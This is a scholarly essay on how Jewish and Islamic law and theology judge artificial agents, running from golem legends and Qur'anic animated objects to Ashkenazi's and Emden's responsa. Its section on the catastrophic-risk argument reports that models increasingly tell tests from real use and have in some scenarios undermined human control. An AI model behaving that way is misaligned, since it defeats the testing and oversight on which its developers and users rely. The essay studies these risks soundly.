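# Artificial Agents and Their Dangers in Jewish and Islamic Law and Theology

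## How the two legal traditions reason, and the argument they are asked to judge

Jewish and Muslim scholars have spent more than a thousand years applying religious law to things their founding texts never mention. Halakha, Jewish religious law, developed from the Bible and Talmud through codes and rulings. Fiqh, Islamic jurisprudence, is the human work of deriving rulings from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and legal reasoning. Long before the computer, scholars in both traditions discussed artificial agents, meaning anything people make that then acts without someone directing each move. Jewish writers told of the golem, a human-like being that a person makes, usually from earth and with sacred letters. Muslim commentators wrote about the spirits that worked at Solomon's command. Jurists in both traditions also ruled on who pays when an ox gores or a fire spreads. Rabbis, Muslim jurists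 and theologians now draw on this material to judge artificial intelligence. The hardest claim for them to judge is the catastrophic-risk argument that advanced AI could escape human control and cause irreversible harm to all or most of humanity.

### How rabbis reach a ruling

Halakha starts from the commandments in the Torah, the first five books of the Bible. Around the year 200, rabbis in the Land of Israel compiled the Mishnah, a terse collection of rulings and disputes, and over the next few centuries scholars there and in Babylonia argued over it line by line. The Talmud consists of the Mishnah and the record of those arguments. Answers are hard to look up in the Talmud because it often leaves disputes unresolved, so medieval and early modern scholars wrote codes that set out the conclusions in order. The two best known are Maimonides' twelfth-century Mishneh Torah and Joseph Karo's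 sixteenth-century Shulchan Aruch. When the codes leave a question open, a person asks a rabbi, who may reply with a responsum, a written answer to a legal question. Rabbis draw on earlier responsa when they write new ones.

Jurists decide hard cases largely by analogy. In *Mishnayos Yadayim Perek 4 Mishnah 3* the rabbis discuss what farmers in Ammon and Moab, east of the Jordan, owe in the seventh year, when fields in the Land of Israel lie fallow. Rabbi Tarfon held that, like farmers in Egypt, they owe the tithe for the poor. Rabbi Elazar ben Azariah held that, like farmers in Babylon, they owe the second tithe, which the owner eats in Jerusalem. Egypt and Babylon both lie outside the Land, but Tarfon argued that Egypt was the better match because it is close enough for the poor of Israel to live on its produce in a year without a harvest. Rabbi Joshua added that the rule for Egypt was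 recent and the rule for Babylon ancient, and that one should argue a new case from a recent one. The rabbis voted for Tarfon's view. The older cases do not settle which similarity matters, and a rabbi who has to decide whether an AI system is more like a golem, an ox or a tool faces the same difficulty.

Contemporary writers reason in the same way, but with more layers of text between them and the Talmud. In *Cloning People and Jewish Law*, written soon after the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, Michael Broyde asked who is the mother of a child whose birth mother is not its genetic parent. He started from an imagined woman who receives an ovary transplant in infancy and later bears a child. She is its mother, he argued, though she has no genetic tie to it. He concluded that a clone's mother is likewise the woman who gives birth to it, and also cited the view of a leading modern authority,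 Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, that a child may have two mothers. To decide whether a clone and its donor are siblings, Broyde turned to the Talmud's case of twins whose mother converted to Judaism while pregnant. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explains that they are brothers because one Jewish woman bore them both. From this and from the Shulchan Aruch, Broyde took the rule that siblings must share a mother or a father, which a clone and its donor do not. He called the result preliminary and invited others to correct it. His rulings can also go beyond a yes or a no, since he sorts conduct in this field into obligatory, commendable, permissible, discouraged and prohibited.

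Jews differ over how far halakha binds them. Orthodox Jews regard it as binding and divine in origin. Haredi Orthodox communities, often called ultra-Orthodox, keep their distance from secular culture and defer to a small number of eminent rabbis on questions well beyond ritual. Modern Orthodox Jews follow the same codes but embrace university education and modern professions. Conservative Judaism also treats halakha as binding, but its scholars study it as law that has changed and can keep changing. Its law committee sometimes approves conflicting responsa on the same question.

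### How Muslim jurists reach a ruling

Muslim jurists begin with the Qur'an, which Muslims hold to be God's word and contains comparatively little law. They turn next to the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved, which scholars grade largely by the reliability of the people who passed each one down. Sunni jurists add the consensus of scholars, and then analogy (*qiyas*).

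Analogy in fiqh has a stricter form than the exchange between Tarfon and Elazar. The jurist needs an original case with a known ruling, a new case, and a cause (*'illa*) that explains the known ruling and is also present in the new case. In the textbook example, the Qur'an prohibits wine, and a jurist who identifies intoxication as the cause extends the prohibition to any other drink that intoxicates. If the jurist picks the wrong cause, or the new case lacks it, the analogy fails. A jurist who compares AI to something forbidden, such as an idol, must therefore identify the feature that made the older thing forbidden and find it in the machine, because resemblance alone is not enough.

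The large majority of Muslims are Sunni. Sunni Islam has four surviving schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which accept one another as legitimate but differ on method and detail. Shi'i Muslims hold that after the Prophet's death, authority passed to a line of imams from his family. Jurists of the largest Shi'i group, the Twelvers, draw on the imams' teachings as well as the Prophet's, reject *qiyas*, and count reason as a source of law. Ordinary Twelvers follow a senior jurist, normally a living one.

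A Muslim with a question puts it to a qualified jurist, whose reply is a fatwa. Unlike a judge's verdict, which binds the parties to a case, a fatwa is non-binding, and the person who receives it may ask another scholar. Jurists also meet in academies and issue joint resolutions, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy did on AI in 2025. How such a resolution, or a responsum, comes to bind a community is a separate question from how its drafters reason. The ruling classifies an act as obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden, a scale very close to Broyde's.

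### Theology beside the law

Fiqh concerns what people must and may do, while kalam, Islamic systematic theology, concerns what is true of God and the world, including whether created things cause anything and in what sense people own their acts. Of the three most important schools of kalam, the Mu'tazili, strongest in the early centuries, gave reason the widest scope. The Ash'ari and Maturidi schools, named after their founders, became the mainstream of Sunni theology.

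One of their disputes bears directly on legal method. Theologians asked whether a person of sound mind who has never heard of Islam must still answer to God. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Religion*, the Mu'tazili 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) and al-Maturidi (d. 944) held that such a person is responsible for believing that God exists and is just, and for leading a morally good life. Ash'ari theologians held that an act is good or bad because God commands or forbids it, so reason alone cannot establish a duty. On the first view, a thinker can recognise a great harm as wrong before finding any text about it, while on the second, the jurist needs a text or a principle drawn from one. The two views differ less in practice, because there are many texts against killing and destruction.

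The two disciplines also differ in the proof they require. Philosophers in the Islamic world prized demonstration, which derives a certain conclusion from certain premises. The Ash'ari theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) argued in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* that their proofs of twenty theses fell short of this standard. Jurists have never required demonstration, and most rulings in fiqh rest on what the jurist judges more probable. An argument about AI that is clearly not a demonstration may therefore still carry weight in a fatwa.

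### What the law has not forbidden

Neither the Talmud nor the Qur'an contains a rule about machine learning, so much depends on how jurists treat matters the texts don't address. Muslim jurists apply the maxim that the original state of things is permissibility (*ibaha*). They cite Qur'an 2:29, according to which God created everything on the earth for people, and a hadith that treats what God was silent about as pardoned. The maxim covers objects and ordinary dealings, but acts of worship are presumed impermissible, so a new ritual needs positive authority.

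Even where the maxim applies, it has had critics. Early legal theorists disagreed over whether acts that revelation does not address are permitted, forbidden, or of unknown status. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), an Ash'ari theologian who also wrote on legal theory, held that beneficial things are permitted by default and harmful things forbidden. Among Twelver Shi'is, the Usuli jurists, whose approach prevailed, presume that a believer is free of any prohibition for which there is no proof, while their Akhbari opponents counselled precaution where a thing might be forbidden. Their dispute is several centuries old and similar in form to the present one over AI.

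The comparable halakhic rule appears in the Tiferet Yisrael, a nineteenth-century commentary on the Mishnah by the German rabbi Israel Lifschitz (1782–1860), in his remarks on the same passage about Ammon and Moab in Mishnah Yadayim. Steinberg and Loike quote it in *Human Cloning* as "Anything which we have no reason to prohibit is permitted". Permission needs no justification because the Torah lists what is forbidden and does not try to list everything that is permitted.

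The passage that gave rise to the rule contains a second principle for placing the burden of proof. Rabbi Ishmael told Elazar ben Azariah to produce his proof, because whoever takes the stricter view bears the burden. Elazar replied that he had kept to the usual sequence of tithes and Tarfon had departed from it, so Tarfon should bring the proof. By this reasoning, the burden falls on whoever departs from the established order. On most questions about a new technology, the two principles put the burden on opposite sides.

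Steinberg and Loike, who wrote in 1998 and said they did not intend to issue a ruling, attach conditions to the permissive rule. They describe the Jewish attitude to innovations of unclear outcome as conservative and careful. They allow people to alter nature only if the act itself breaks no law, if it leads to no unavoidable or irreversible result that the law prohibits, and if it brings people more benefit than damage. The second condition rules out an irreversible result only if the law prohibits that result. Mass death would clearly qualify, but a permanent loss of human influence over events might not, unless someone could name the prohibition it breaks.

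Broyde writes that the rabbis of any generation may temporarily forbid a permitted act if they fear it will lead to serious violations, but that rabbis after the Talmud lack the authority to make such bans permanent. He calls the inclination to forbid the unknown morally commendable but regrets any prohibition that rests only on a failure to understand, because those able to resolve the matter have a duty to do so.

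### The catastrophic-risk argument in four steps

The argument that these methods have to meet runs as follows:

1. AI systems become very capable.
2. Their goals may not be those that people intended.
3. People may lose control of them.
4. The harm may be universal and irreversible.

The steps depend on one another. Losing control becomes a serious prospect only when a system is very capable and has the wrong goals. A very capable system with the intended goals is a powerful servant, and owners can switch off a system that has the wrong goals but little capability. Even when both conditions hold, the fourth step is a separate claim, since people might lose control of a system that does only local damage.

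For the first step, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities were rising quickly but unevenly. Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some simple tasks. The assessment, by over 100 experts including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded that progress could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030.

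The second step rests on how developers make these systems. They train a model on very large amounts of data, adjusting the strength of millions or billions of internal connections until its outputs improve, rather than writing out the rules by which it acts. Its inner workings remain poorly understood. A model can therefore do well in training for reasons that its makers did not intend and cannot easily see. Testing may not reveal the problem because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

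*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the third step as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might cede control passively, or the systems might actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. Humans might also release highly independent systems on purpose, in which case the law would have an ordinary human wrongdoer to deal with. This definition already includes part of the fourth step, irreversibility. The claim that the harm would reach everyone is a further inference from how capable and widespread the systems would be.

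Experts disagree about all this, especially how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas. The Singapore document, from August 2026, cites evidence that present systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scored existing studies on whether they measure what they claim to and whether their results hold outside the test. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but it attributed that rating to the immaturity of the science of testing and did not conclude that the risk is low.

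A jurist can respond differently to each step of the argument. The growth of capability is a question of fact, and on such questions rabbis and muftis consult experts, as they consult doctors about whether a patient may safely fast. The second step assumes that a machine can have goals, which can be challenged on theological as well as engineering grounds. The last step raises the question of whether God would allow humanity to be destroyed. The four steps describe what may happen and do not by themselves establish a duty. Anyone who wants to derive a ban or an obligation to slow down from them has to add a premise about how much an uncertain harm weighs against a permitted and useful act.

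Much here depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rabbi Ishmael's principle puts it on those who would forbid advanced AI, and the October review does not prove their case. Elazar ben Azariah's puts it on the people building something new, so the review's finding that nobody can yet measure the danger well counts against them.

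## Stories of made beings: the golem, the calf and the clay birds

Jewish and Muslim writers on AI often begin with a story in which a person makes something that moves, breathes or bellows. In some, the maker loses control of what he has made. In others, the thing only appears to be alive, and people who believe in it come to harm. Stories about false life do not support the third step of the catastrophic-risk argument, which is loss of control.

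### The Talmud's silent man

The oldest Jewish story takes up a few lines of the Babylonian Talmud, which reached roughly its present form around the sixth century. Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, cites a verse of Isaiah (59:2) in which sins separate people from God, and infers that people without sin could create a world. Then, in the Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira (Sanhedrin 65b). When Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, he concludes that a colleague made the man and tells him to return to dust. The meaning of the Aramaic word translated as "colleague" is open to dispute. *Three Golems I Have Known* (Dauber, 2023) quotes a translation that has "magicians" instead, which makes Zeira's remark sound like an accusation of sorcery.

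Rava's man threatens nobody. He fails at speech, and one sentence from Zeira ends him.

The passage goes on to two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, who studied the "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, produced a calf a third grown, and ate it. The rabbis return to this calf two pages later (67b), when they sort magic into three kinds. Performing real sorcery is a capital crime, creating an illusion is forbidden but not punished, and what Hanina and Oshaya did is permitted from the outset. Rabbenu Hananel, an eleventh-century commentator in North Africa, thought that Rava's man was also an illusion rather than a living man, and that Rava staged it to show how Pharaoh's magicians had worked.

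### Making a golem with letters

The surviving *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation") may or may not be the book that Hanina and Oshaya studied. It is a short, obscure Hebrew work that scholars date anywhere from the second century to the ninth. In it, God forms every soul by combining the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Most of the book is speculation about the cosmos, but some medieval readers in France and Germany used it as a manual for making a golem.

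Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern academic study of Jewish mysticism, traced this development in an encyclopedia article now published as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. Early in the twelfth century, Judah ben Barzillai wrote that mastering the book gave the sages the power to create living beings, but only for contemplation. When they wanted to eat their calf, they forgot all they had learned. Over the next century or so, the German Pietists, a circle of Jewish mystics in the Rhineland, developed the idea into a ritual. In the Bible and the Talmud, *golem* means something unformed. The Pietists were the first to regularly use it to mean an artificial man.

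Dauber quotes the instructions in a thirteenth-century commentary that bears the name of Saadia Gaon. The maker kneads a figure from virgin earth, buries it, draws a circle around it and walks the circle 442 times while reciting sequences of letters. The creature then rises alive. To destroy it, he walks backward and recites the sequences in reverse, and it sinks into the ground. In other legends, the makers write *emet* ("truth") on the golem's forehead and destroy it by erasing the first letter, which leaves *met* ("dead").

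In most sources, the golem cannot speak. According to a prayer-book commentary of 1560, in a collection of texts on Sefaria, a man can make a creature using the *Sefer Yetzirah*, but only God can give it speech. In a legend about the sage Ben Sira, however, the golem does talk. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) recounts that it begs its makers never to repeat the experiment, and they erase the letter. Scholem interpreted its plea as a warning against idol worship.

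### The golem that kept growing

From the fifteenth century, German Jews told of golems that worked as servants, and by the seventeenth such tales were common. The golem becomes dangerous in a story about Elijah of Chelm (d. 1583), a Polish rabbi known as a Ba'al Shem, a master of holy names. His descendant Jacob Emden (d. 1776) told the story as an aside in a responsum, saying that he had heard it from his father. In Leiman's translation (*Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, 2007), Elijah saw his golem growing larger and larger and feared that it would "destroy the universe". The golem scarred his face as he pulled the name of God from its forehead, and then it crumbled to dust.

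Emden wrote almost two centuries after Elijah's death, so his responsum is good evidence of what the family believed but poor evidence of what happened. An older account, from outside the family, is a letter by Christoph Arnold about the golems of Polish Jews, which the Christian Hebraist Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674. In it, a clay household servant grows every day until its master can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots, and when it bends down he erases the letter on its forehead. The clay collapses on him and kills him.

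This story comes closer to the argument about AI than any other in either tradition. A man makes a useful servant, its power increases beyond what he planned, and by the time he acts, stopping it is dangerous. Emden's version even includes the fear of universal destruction, the fourth step of the argument. The story has no counterpart to the second step, because nothing in it suggests that the golem wants anything. The golem is dangerous only because of its size. The stopping mechanism also still works at the end, so by the Singapore Consensus's definition Elijah has not lost control, though stopping the golem leaves him with a scar.

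Scholem attributed the golem's growth to "telluric" forces, the powers of the raw earth it is made from, while Dauber attributes it to the divine name. Dauber quotes a fuller version of the tale, which he credits to Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. In that version the golem grows because of the name on its forehead. Dauber argues that nobody can use the name without losing control, because the name is beyond human control. This claims too much for the tradition as a whole, since in the medieval rituals the makers use holy names and then calmly dissolve what they made. But it fits the Chelm story well, because the name that animates the golem also makes it outgrow its master.

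Elijah of Chelm's contemporaries are not known to have rebuked him, and Emden did not use the story to forbid making golems. He and his father were discussing whether a golem could count toward a prayer quorum. The one person who turned back before finishing was Elijah of Vilna (1720–1797), the leading Talmudist of his age, who told a disciple that he had begun to make a golem as a boy and stopped because of a vision.

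### How the legend reached Rabbi Loew

The best-known golem story is about Judah Loew of Prague (d. 1609), often called the Maharal. In the usual version, he animates a clay servant with a slip of paper bearing the name of God and removes the paper before each Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he gets the paper back. The maker causes the failure by skipping a safe routine once. In the version that David Gantt Gurley retells in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, the rabbi must calm and trick the golem before he can take the paper.

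No evidence connects the story to Loew's lifetime. Leiman notes in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* that no golem appears in Loew's many books, his epitaph, a biography published in 1745, or the chronicle of his contemporary David Gans. In a 1780 sermon, the Prague-born Talmudist Yedidiah Tiah Weil tried to prove that golems had existed close to his own time. He named those of Avigdor Kara of Prague and Elijah of Chelm, but not Loew's. Leiman infers that the story became linked to Loew after 1780 and before 1835. Scholem dated its transfer from Elijah to Loew to the second half of the eighteenth century. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the earliest known version of the Loew story to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn.

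Leopold Weisel's 1847 version became the standard one. In 1909 Yudel Rosenberg published a book about the golem and claimed that Loew's son-in-law had written it. Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* points out that Rosenberg mistakenly put Rudolf II on the throne in 1573, when Maximilian II was still emperor, and gave Prague a cardinal who seems never to have existed. Rosenberg's golem protects the Jews from the charge that they murder Christians for their blood. The golem has this role in no early source, though the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz had already imagined a golem defending Jews in 1894. Rosenberg's golem also causes trouble by doing exactly as it is told. When the rabbi's wife sends it to fetch water, it keeps bringing water until the house floods.

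That episode matters for AI because writers now use the golem to illustrate the second step. *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, in the Atlanta Jewish Times, uses a golem that carries out orders without common sense to show how hard it is to get machines to do what people mean. The comparison is apt, but it rests on a story from 1909, and the golem of Chelm neither disobeys nor misreads its orders.

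### The calf, the staff and the birds

The Qur'an, which Muslims date to 610–632, contains three stories in which matter comes to life or seems to. In one (20:85–97), a man named al-Samiri makes the people's gold ornaments into "a calf, a body that lowed" while Moses is away on the mountain, and the people worship it. When Moses questions him, al-Samiri replies that he saw what others did not, took a handful from the messenger's track and threw it in. Commentators commonly explained the handful as dust from the hoofprint of the angel Gabriel's horse. They disagreed over whether the gold turned into flesh and blood or the calf was hollow and lowed because wind blew through it. Moses sends al-Samiri away, burns the calf and scatters it in the sea.

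Two verses of the Qur'an give the test that the worshippers should have applied to the calf. It did not speak to them or guide them (7:148), and it could neither answer them nor do them harm or good (20:89). Rabbi Zeira also tested for speech, and a chatbot passes that test. A Muslim who wants to compare chatbots with the calf therefore cannot rely on the calf's silence. The calf was forbidden because people worshipped it, so the comparison has to show that people worship chatbots.

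The crowd gets out of hand, but the calf never does. Aaron, whom Moses left in charge, says that the people overpowered him and almost killed him (7:150). If this is a loss of control, it is the passive kind, since the calf has no power to take anything from anyone.

In the story of Pharaoh's sorcerers, the deception is deliberate. They throw down ropes and staffs and bewitch the onlookers' eyes (7:116) so that the objects seem to move (20:66). When Moses throws down his own staff, God makes it swallow their fakes, exposing the illusion. The sorcerers, who can recognize a trick, bow down in belief.

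Of the Qur'an's stories about made or animated things, an earlier scene with the same staff comes closest to describing a runaway artefact. When God first tells Moses to throw the staff down, it writhes like a snake, and Moses flees without looking back (27:10; 28:31). God tells him to pick it up without fear, because it will return to its former state (20:21). Early commentators add that before Pharaoh the snake rushed at the throne, and Moses called it off when Pharaoh begged him to. The story includes terror at an object that has come alive, but God animates the staff and guarantees that it can be changed back, so Moses neither makes a living thing nor loses control of one.

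The story of the clay birds is the only one of the three in which a human makes something that really lives. Jesus shapes the likeness of a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it becomes a bird "by God's permission" (Qur'an 3:49). In 5:110 God repeats this and says that the shaping was also by his permission. An older version appears in the *Infancy Gospel of Thomas*, a Christian text probably of the second century, in which the child Jesus makes sparrows on the Sabbath. Muslim commentators passed on a report from Wahb ibn Munabbih (d. about 730) that the bird flew only while people were watching and fell dead once it was out of sight, so that a creature's work would remain distinct from the Creator's. This limit is built into the bird from the beginning, so nobody has to intervene.

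A well-known hadith uses the same idea as a threat against the makers of images. On the Day of Resurrection, God will tell them to give life to what they created, and they will be unable to.

In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, applies the first two stories to AI. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, because both make lifeless things appear to act and both hide what makes them do so, which for AI means the data centres and the low-paid workers who label data. He likens the melting of the people's heirlooms into the calf to the way developers turn a culture's writing and art into undifferentiated training data. He worries about domination by the people who own these systems, and asks that individuals and communities be able to refuse AI without suffering for it. On his account AI remains too firmly under somebody's control,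 which is nearly the opposite of the third step, though a reader might accept both worries.

### Artificial life in the writings of Jabir

The alchemical writings under the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan treat the making of life as a craft that a skilled person could learn, whereas the Qur'an's stories are about prophets and impostors. Muslim tradition regards Jabir as an eighth-century alchemist, but Paul Kraus, who studied the corpus in the 1940s, argued that several authors wrote it in the late ninth and early tenth centuries. In these writings, *takwin* means the artificial generation of minerals, plants, animals and even human beings. Their theory is that everything consists of hot, cold, wet and dry in exact proportions, and that the letters of a thing's Arabic name reveal those proportions. To produce an animal, the alchemist puts measured materials into a vessel in the animal's shape and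 warms it inside a turning sphere that imitates the motion of the heavens.

A golem-maker relies on God's name, and Jesus relies on God's permission to bring the clay birds to life. In the Jabirian writings the result depends on measurement, so a failure means the alchemist got a quantity wrong. The writers treat the creature as under its maker's control and do not discuss how to stop one that its maker cannot control.

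The North African historian Ibn Khaldun (d. 1406) gave the best-known reply in a chapter against alchemy. He was willing to grant that someone with complete knowledge of a human being's components, proportions and stages of growth could make one, but he denied that anyone could have such knowledge. His objection rests on human ignorance, which could in principle be overcome, so it is weaker against modern biology or computing than a doctrine that only God can give life.

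Neither the Qur'anic stories nor the writings of Jabir describe a maker who loses control of what he has made. In Islamic tradition, jinn are forced to serve Solomon, but he did not make them.

### Scholem, Idel and Wiener

Scholem and Moshe Idel, a scholar of Kabbalah who revised much of Scholem's work, disagree about the nature of medieval Jewish golem-making. Scholem held that for the German Pietists it was an ecstatic experience with a symbolic meaning and no practical use. In the introduction to his own book on the golem, published in Spanish by Siruela, Idel prefers to call the practice a technique rather than a rite, because Jewish law neither required nor recommended it. He also says that Scholem tended to date the technique late, to around the start of the thirteenth century, and wavered on the date. In a note to Scholem's article in the Jewish Virtual Library, Idel adds that Arabic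 magic contained descriptions of golem-like artificial men before the Pietists, and that some Jewish authors had access to them. If so, the two traditions shared some of this material.

Idel also suggests that the mood changed because the medieval sages felt close to God and took the power to create as a sign of spiritual perfection, whereas modern people, estranged from God, are frightened by what their own creative power implies.

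In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, called the learning machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. His argument began from a program that had learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. If people gave such a machine a war to win, he warned, it would pursue victory as they had defined it, even where that destroyed what they cared about. The golem gives the book its title, but Wiener illustrated the danger of wishes granted to the letter with other tales: Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, the jinni in a bottle from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In the Jacobs story, a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

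Scholem spoke on the same theme a year later. He had proposed the name Golem Aleph ("Golem Number One") for a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, and its designer, Chaim Pekeris, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem said on 17 June 1965 that the old golem ran on combinations of twenty-two letters and the new one on two symbols, a simplification he thought would have pleased the kabbalists. He added that the old golem grew, while computers would shrink. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but thought the new one seemed able in some ways to learn, and he congratulated its makers on that. He ended by telling the computer and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

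Scholem's speech is partly a joke, and it uses the Prague legend, which he knew had no basis in Loew's life. His comparison of the two machines still identifies a real difference in their capacity to learn. The golem of Chelm is dangerous although it never learns. Scholem congratulated the engineers on their machine's capacity to learn, which Wiener had argued the year before was itself a source of danger.

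### Is the runaway golem a modern invention?

Quoting the golem that turns on its maker as ancient Jewish wisdom about AI is a mistake if that story dates from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Charles Rubin (The New Atlantis, 2013) notes that the early modern stories very rarely involve problems of control and that the familiar version reached its full form in the twentieth century. Scholem also thought the motif of danger was late, perhaps from the seventeenth century, though already implicit in the work of the sixteenth-century kabbalist Moses Cordovero.

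Much of this is right. Neither the Talmud nor the Pietists' instructions describe a dangerous golem. The story of the Sabbath rampage dates from the nineteenth century, and that of the flood of water from 1909. But Arnold's letter appeared in 1674, and Emden wrote his account decades before *Frankenstein* (1818). The fear that a made servant might outgrow its maker is therefore older than industrial machinery and can be explained without modern technology. It is fair to say that this fear is a minor theme in traditional Judaism, and that the major theme is how far human power can imitate God's.

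A legend's date affects how much authority a rabbi can claim for it, though even Emden's version, which appears in a work of law, is a family anecdote that decides no legal question. The date has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a legend is not evidence about machines.

### The golem that can talk

Since the arrival of chatbots, some writers have contrasted them with the golem. A Talmud column in The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that Rava's man kept silent because Rava had not given him a large language model. In *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, published in Evolve, Mitch Marcus, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the golem could think and act but not speak, while ChatGPT speaks fluently but cannot think. He says it cannot think because it only predicts the next word from the words before it, and truth plays no part in the calculation. When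 he asked it for his own biography, it invented a doctorate from Stanford. In his view, releasing such a system to the public deceives people, because they assume that whoever uses language means something by it.

Marcus expected such a system to fail a simple word problem about apples unless it had seen many like it. That prediction has held up poorly, since leading models now solve Olympiad problems. He can still maintain that the system means nothing by its answers, because no test score can settle that question. His picture of the golem is also open to challenge, since several sources deny it an intellectual soul, and in Yiddish *goylem* came to mean a fool.

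If only God can confer speech, as the commentary of 1560 holds, then either a chatbot's output is not speech in the relevant sense or the commentator was wrong. Marcus takes the first view, and most rabbis would probably agree. But then Zeira's test no longer works as he used it, because an answer would not have told him whether the creature was human.

A system that talks persuasively and means nothing by it resembles the lowing calf and the sorcerers' ropes more than it resembles Elijah's golem. Marcus's complaint about deception is close to Chaudhary's, but neither addresses the danger Elijah faced. His golem grew too strong for him to handle safely, and the ability to talk would not have made it any safer.

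## What an artificial being is in Jewish law

The golem entered Jewish law in 1712, when Jacob Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, asked whether one could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten that prayers such as Kaddish require. The date comes from Yosie Levine's biography of Ashkenazi, on which Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) draws. To answer the question, Ashkenazi had to explain why Rabbi Zeira was free to destroy Rava's man. Rabbis now turn to his answer when asked whether an AI system could be a person, and it also bears on whether switching one off could be wrong.

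### Ashkenazi's argument

The responsum is number 93 in Ashkenazi's collection, and Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* gives it in Hebrew and English. Ashkenazi first argues against the golem that in Leviticus 22:32 God asks to be sanctified among the children of Israel, and a golem is nobody's child. He then argues in its favour that the Talmud treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent (Sanhedrin 19b), because the Bible credits Michal with five sons whom Merab bore. A golem is the handiwork of a righteous man, so perhaps it counts as his offspring too.

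Ashkenazi uses the story of Rava's man to decide that a golem does not count toward a quorum. Zeira killed the man by telling him to return to dust. Ashkenazi reasons that if the man could have helped make up a quorum, he would have had a use, and Zeira would not have removed a useful being from the world.

If the golem might have been a Jew fit for the quorum, Zeira had a much better reason to spare him than his usefulness, because killing him would be murder. Ashkenazi answers this objection with Genesis 9:6, "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed". The Hebrew for "by man" can also mean "in man". Ashkenazi joins it to the words before it, so that the verse concerns the blood of a man in a man, which he takes to mean a human being formed in a mother's womb. Rava's man was not formed in a womb, so on this reading killing him was not bloodshed. Ashkenazi admits that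 the verse has other interpretations. Daniel Nevins, a Conservative rabbi, points out in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) that Rabbi Ishmael in the Talmud derived a ban on abortion by non-Jews from the same phrase.

### Why Zeira could destroy the golem

Ashkenazi holds that killing a golem is not murder because of how the golem came into being. He separately infers that the golem was useless from the fact that Zeira destroyed it, and he never mentions its mind. Modern summaries tend to merge these points. In Jewish Journal's version, Ashkenazi concludes that the golem was never fully human because nobody regarded Zeira as a murderer. But he had already ruled out murder from the verse, and could have stopped there if that had settled the golem's standing. He went on to discuss usefulness because he thought a being without protection from killing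 might still count among the ten Jews needed for prayer.

Both parts of the argument can be challenged. Genesis 9:6 lays down a penalty, and in halakha an act can be forbidden even when no court may punish it. Maimonides rules that someone who kills an attacker he could have stopped by wounding has shed blood, though a court does not execute him. Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist at the University of Maryland, took Ashkenazi to mean only that killing a golem might not carry the death penalty (*Religion and the Robot*, in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, 1966). But Ashkenazi goes further and writes that the act involves no prohibition of bloodshed.

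The inference from usefulness is weaker still. Zeira may have had plenty of men to pray with, or may not have considered the question. Even if he judged the creature useless, we cannot tell why from the story. Rava's man had no mother, could not speak and, on most accounts, had no understanding, and a single case that combines all three features cannot show which of them mattered.

In his own responsum on the golem (2:82), which Nevins prints in Hebrew, Emden wonders why his father hesitated. He argues that deaf-mutes, people without understanding and children do not count toward the quorum, though they are Jews, have at least some understanding, and anyone who kills them is guilty. A golem, which has no understanding, obviously can't count either. Emden then considers the objection that Rava sent the man he had created on an errand, so the man must have been able to hear, and the law treats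 a person who can hear but not speak as fully competent. He replies that a creature able to hear would also have been able to speak, so the man must have followed hints and gestures, as a dog learns to fetch and carry. Citing a kabbalistic book, he adds that a golem has only the vitality of an animal, so killing it is no transgression, and he calls it a beast in human form.

Ashkenazi and his son Emden therefore reach the same ruling for different reasons. By Ashkenazi's reasoning, killing a golem would not be murder however much the golem improved, because its origin can't change. Emden permits the killing because the golem lacks understanding, so his permission wouldn't cover a creature that understood what it heard.

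### Birth, speech, understanding and soul

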